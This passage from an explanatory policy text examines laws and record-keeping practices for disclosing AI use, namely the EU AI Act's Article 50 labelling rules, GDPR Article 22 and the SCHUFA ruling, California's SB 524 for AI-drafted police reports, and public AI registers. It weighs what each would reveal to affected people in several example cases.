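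## Laws and records that require AI use to be disclosed

No detector can recover the analyst's first estimate of 40 weeks, or the model's answer of 60, from the finished bridge report. Someone would have to record both estimates, or at least tell the council that the analyst had consulted a model. Some laws now require organizations to disclose AI use, but each covers only certain texts or decisions.

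### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026 and has two rules about text. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers, the organizations that use AI in their work, must label some of the AI text they publish. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the deployer is the employer, not the individual employee, so the duty to label would fall on a city rather than on its analyst.

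The labelling rule covers text that AI wrote or altered and that the deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if either a person has reviewed it or an editor has overseen it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorizes in criminal investigations are also exempt.

In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains how it reads these terms, though the EU's courts have the final say. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it. Internal documents and professional correspondence don't count, and a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations also falls outside the rule. Public administration and the courts count as matters of public interest. The exemption applies only if someone who knows the subject examines the substance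 and checks the facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval isn't enough.

Suppose the bridge is in an EU city and a model wrote several paragraphs of the report. The report needs no label while it circulates internally among the analyst, the chief engineer and the councillors. The rule applies once the city puts the report on its website. The city can still leave the label off if the chief engineer checked the facts, but not if she only skimmed the report. The city also loses the exemption if a colleague asks a model to rewrite a passage after she has signed, even if her review was careful.

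If the analyst took only the figure from the model and wrote every sentence herself, the document contains no AI text to label. The marking rule has a similar gap because the guidelines exclude short strings of numbers or words, such as "60 weeks". AI summaries need a mark, but grammar corrections and translations don't.

The exemption for reviewed text has a reasonable defence. If every use of AI required a label, most documents would soon have one, and labels that only identify AI have done little to change how much people rely on a text. Naming a person responsible for the content may protect readers better. But the exemption removes the label from signed, official-looking documents, where readers are least likely to suspect AI, and it assumes the review happened.

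Outsiders may find it hard to check whether a person reviewed a text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply with Article 50. Most organizations that sign its section on labelling must have a policy for human review and publish a contact for whoever holds editorial responsibility, but they don't have to document the review of any particular text. If the café owner doubts that anyone checked the 48-week figure, the city could show him its policy but might have no record of what the chief engineer did.

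### What the EU has delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave providers extra time, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output of systems on the market before 2 August. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) sets out the dates. The extension didn't cover deployers' duty to label and has now expired, so all of Article 50 applies.

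The code of practice is voluntary, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Providers that sign agree to watermark text of 200 tokens or more and to attach digitally signed metadata to files that can carry it. They may choose whether to log outputs, and the code rules out any general commitment to keep users' prompts.

The longer delay affects people like the asylum claimants. The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help authorities examine asylum applications and those that help courts research facts and law. Under Article 26(11), an organization that uses such a system to make or help make a decision about someone must tell that person. The high-risk duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's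 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

Under the EU AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision, provided it doesn't profile people. A provider could argue that summarizing an interview is preparatory. A critic could answer that leaving an arrest out of the summary does influence the decision. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, which is closer to what a claimant needs than a label, but it only covers systems classified as high-risk.

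### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with explicit consent, or authorized by another law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

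The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organization can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

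The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

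SCHUFA matters for hidden AI because the court considered how much the decision-maker had relied on the machine, even though a person made the final decision. The court didn't say how much reliance is enough, and a high rate of agreement with the software doesn't by itself show how much people rely on it. Prison officials in Catalonia rarely change the software's risk rating, but some of them might have reached the same rating unaided. Measuring their reliance would require the ratings they gave before seeing the software's.

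Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals that use their personal data. The bridge report isn't about the café owner, so he couldn't use the ruling even if the analyst had copied the AI's figure outright. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and SCHUFA doesn't bind its courts. Under a 2025 British law, the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The EU may change its GDPR too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments were still under negotiation after the AI omnibus had passed.

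A general duty to give reasons can sometimes expose AI use without mentioning AI. US federal agencies must show reasoned decision-making when they write rules, and courts can overturn rules that fall short. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. Former officials warn that courts could overturn rules made this way. An opponent would still have to sue and have some reason to ask how the agency sorted the comments.

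### California's law on AI-drafted police reports

California has gone further for police reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, making California the first US state to require police to disclose when they use AI to write reports, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Software such as Axon's Draft One turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft, which the officer is supposed to review and finish. Supporters say this saves time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025).

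California's *SB 524* applies to any official police report written fully or partly by AI. The report must name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. Police1 reports that the disclosure must appear on every page, but according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, it can also appear in the body of the text.

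The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. According to a press release from the California Senate, they have to record who created the report and which footage it relied on. An AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement unless it is the official report, so a lawyer can't simply treat the first draft as the officer's own words.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a proper human review removes the need for a label. California's SB 524 requires both the officer's review and the label, so a defence lawyer who reads the police report learns that AI was used even if the officer reviewed it carefully.

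The retained draft is more useful to that lawyer than the label, because the label is the same whether the software wrote one sentence or the whole report. If the final report says that a driver "became aggressive", she can check the draft to see whether the software or the officer introduced the phrase. If the software did, she can compare the phrase with the footage. If the officer did, she can ask him why.

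But the draft can't show what the officer remembered before he read it. If he left "became aggressive" in place, he may have agreed with it from memory, or the draft may have changed his memory. Spearing and colleagues found that errors in an AI-generated police report could distort what readers remembered of an incident. A few sentences written by the officer before the software showed him anything would help to show which had happened, but the law doesn't require them.

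The law also doesn't seem to cover an officer who asks a chatbot whether an arrest was justified and then writes the report himself. That conversation could influence the report more than an AI-written draft that he corrected thoroughly.

### A register that went from none to six

Public registers list the AI systems that an authority uses, rather than labelling each document. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to report every year on high-risk automated decision systems. These are systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on housing, jobs or criminal justice.

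In California's first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, state agencies reported none. Deirdre Mulligan, a technology law expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Johnson (2025) that this was surprising, given how widely governments use tools that assign risk scores. The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, one in development and one that its agency had tried and dropped.

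Most of the increase can't come from new technology. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that one of the six is COMPAS, which the prison system has used to assess people in custody for at least a decade. Another scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from 1 to 5, and those who score 5 are barred from certain programmes that prepare people for release. A tool like that seems clearly to meet the definition.

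The department surveyed 182 agencies for the second inventory, and four of them reported systems that made the final list. It asked follow-up questions, but each agency decided for itself whether a system qualified. Six other agencies, including the state's transportation department, reported systems and then withdrew them. They may have been right to, because the definition leaves room for judgment and a register full of harmless software would be less useful. But an agency that prefers not to appear has a say in whether it does, and the inventory's total of six systems depends on how 182 agencies read a one-sentence legal definition.

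The survey prompted agencies to look again at what they had, and the entries contain details that the people affected might want. According to the entry for the 1-to-5 score, prison staff can't change an automated score, and an appeal has to go to the county that supplied the criminal record. A prisoner who knew only that he had been turned down for a programme could learn from the entry where to complain.

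AI registers list systems, but much hidden AI use involves a general chatbot that nobody bought for making decisions. A register wouldn't include an engineer's question to a language model about a bridge. Even a complete register would show only that a tool was available, not whether an official used it in a particular case or followed its advice.

### Records that capture influence

An office can keep better records than any of these laws require. The simplest is the full conversation with the AI, including prompts and answers. The chat logs in Kingsland showed where the ordinance's wording came from and how little the city changed it.

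Prompts matter because they show what the person was looking for, which may not be clear from the answers alone. The model may have shaped the analyst's estimate if she asked, "How long will this repair take?", but if she asked for "five reasons why this repair will take 48 weeks", she had already chosen the number and wanted support for it.

There is some evidence that showing people the instructions behind an AI's output changes how much they rely on it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a chatbot was less persuasive when they revealed its instructions and aim, and they estimate that this held for all 60 policy issues. They caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such disclosures, and that an organization could misreport its aim, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Showing the councillors the analyst's prompt would probably have less effect, because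 it has no hidden aim to reveal.

An analyst can fill a gap in the chat log by writing down her own judgment before she consults the AI. With both records on file, anyone can calculate how much weight she gave the model's figure. For a decision that isn't a number, she could write two or three sentences on what she would recommend and why.

Recording people's verdicts before they see the AI's assessment is more useful for detecting its influence than for preventing it. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, giving a verdict first didn't protect people from the AI's wrong assessment, but the researchers needed those first verdicts to see how many people it had led away from the correct answer. An employer that kept such records for a year could find out whether its AI was improving its staff's estimates or making them worse.

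An analyst should record her own estimate before asking the model, because a "first" estimate filled in afterward makes the record worthless. Office software could withhold the AI's answer until she enters a figure, though she could still ask a chatbot on her phone. She should also keep her figure out of the prompt, because the AI that Everett and colleagues tested tended to repeat the diagnoses doctors had already entered. Committing first may also reduce accuracy slightly when the AI is good, though the small difference in their trial could be due to chance.

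The third kind of record is a source note attached to each claim. For the bridge, it could read "48 weeks (own estimate 40, raised after a language model suggested 60)." A council that received this note would learn more about the AI's role than it could from any label. One of the Italian firms that Cristofaro and colleagues studied kept such notes in its decision memos, but nobody measured whether they improved its decisions. The notes also work only if everyone who shortens the document has to keep them.

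### What the records cost

Writing down a first estimate takes about a minute, but source notes take longer. The AI summaries in the Home Office pilot saved 23 minutes per transcript. If each note took one minute, a caseworker who had to source 23 claims would lose all of that time, so it makes sense to limit the notes to the few claims on which the conclusion depends.

Privacy is a more serious problem for chat logs. An asylum interview can contain names of relatives, medical details and an account of torture, and every extra copy could leak. The EU's code reflects this concern by requiring providers that choose to log outputs to give users control over what is stored and for how long, and to delete the logs once they have served their purpose. A public office could follow California's example and keep the log for as long as it keeps the final document, while letting only courts, auditors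 and the person affected see it.

The loss of candour is the hardest drawback to estimate. Chatbots are useful partly because people can think aloud with them, asking naive questions or testing the case against their own proposals. An official who expects a reporter to read every prompt may stop doing that, or may move the conversation to a private account, where no record will exist. Other officials have presumably noticed that one of the Kingsland city manager's prompts became a headline.

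Recording only an analyst's first estimate, the AI's answer and the final figure would do less harm than keeping a fuller log. It would show how far the analyst's estimate moved without exposing every clumsy question she asked. But it would leave out the AI's influence on framing and wording, so the fuller log is probably worth the harm for documents used to decide someone's liberty or legal status.

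### What four readers would have learned

The council in Kingsland, the British asylum claimants, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador and Judge Neals all lacked information about AI use, and none of them was in a place where these EU or California rules applied. The table shows what each would probably have learned if the rules had applied, assuming California's police rule also covered the kind of document involved.

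| Rule or record | Council | Claimant | Client | Signing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 label | Only if the city published the draft without proper review | No, her case file isn't published | Not on delivery, perhaps on publication | No, an intern's research is internal |
| High-risk notice, from December 2027 | No | Yes, unless the tool counts as preparatory | No | No, the notice goes to the people affected |
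| Article 22 and SCHUFA | No | Only if the AI output in effect decided the claim | No | No |
| Police-report rule, extended | Yes, with the first draft | Probably not, since the caseworker writes the decision | Yes | Yes, if the intern complied |
| Public register | No | That the tool exists, not what it said about her | No | No |
| Kept prompts, answers and first judgments | Yes, on request | Yes, if she has a right to see them | Yes, if the contract requires them | Only for tools the court provides |

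The claimant can rely on the most laws, but she still might not get the information she needs. A notice that the Home Office used AI wouldn't reveal that the summary had confused two dates. With a copy of the summary, she could find and correct the error before the caseworker decided. The department already holds the summary, so sending it to her would cost much less than producing most of the records above.

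Even without a law, a government that commissions a health plan can write into the contract that the consultants must disclose any AI use and hand over the source of every citation. Consultants could still lie, but a false statement would be a breach of contract. With such terms, the province would have had grounds to demand the records before it published the plan.

Disclosure rules and software logs would have helped Judge Neals the least. A disclosure rule would have relied on the intern who had ignored the ban on AI to report using it, and a log of the court's own software wouldn't have included an outside chatbot. Requiring staff to attach the cases they cite, as Judge Wingate now does, would have let Neals catch the misreported rulings even if he didn't know they came from AI.
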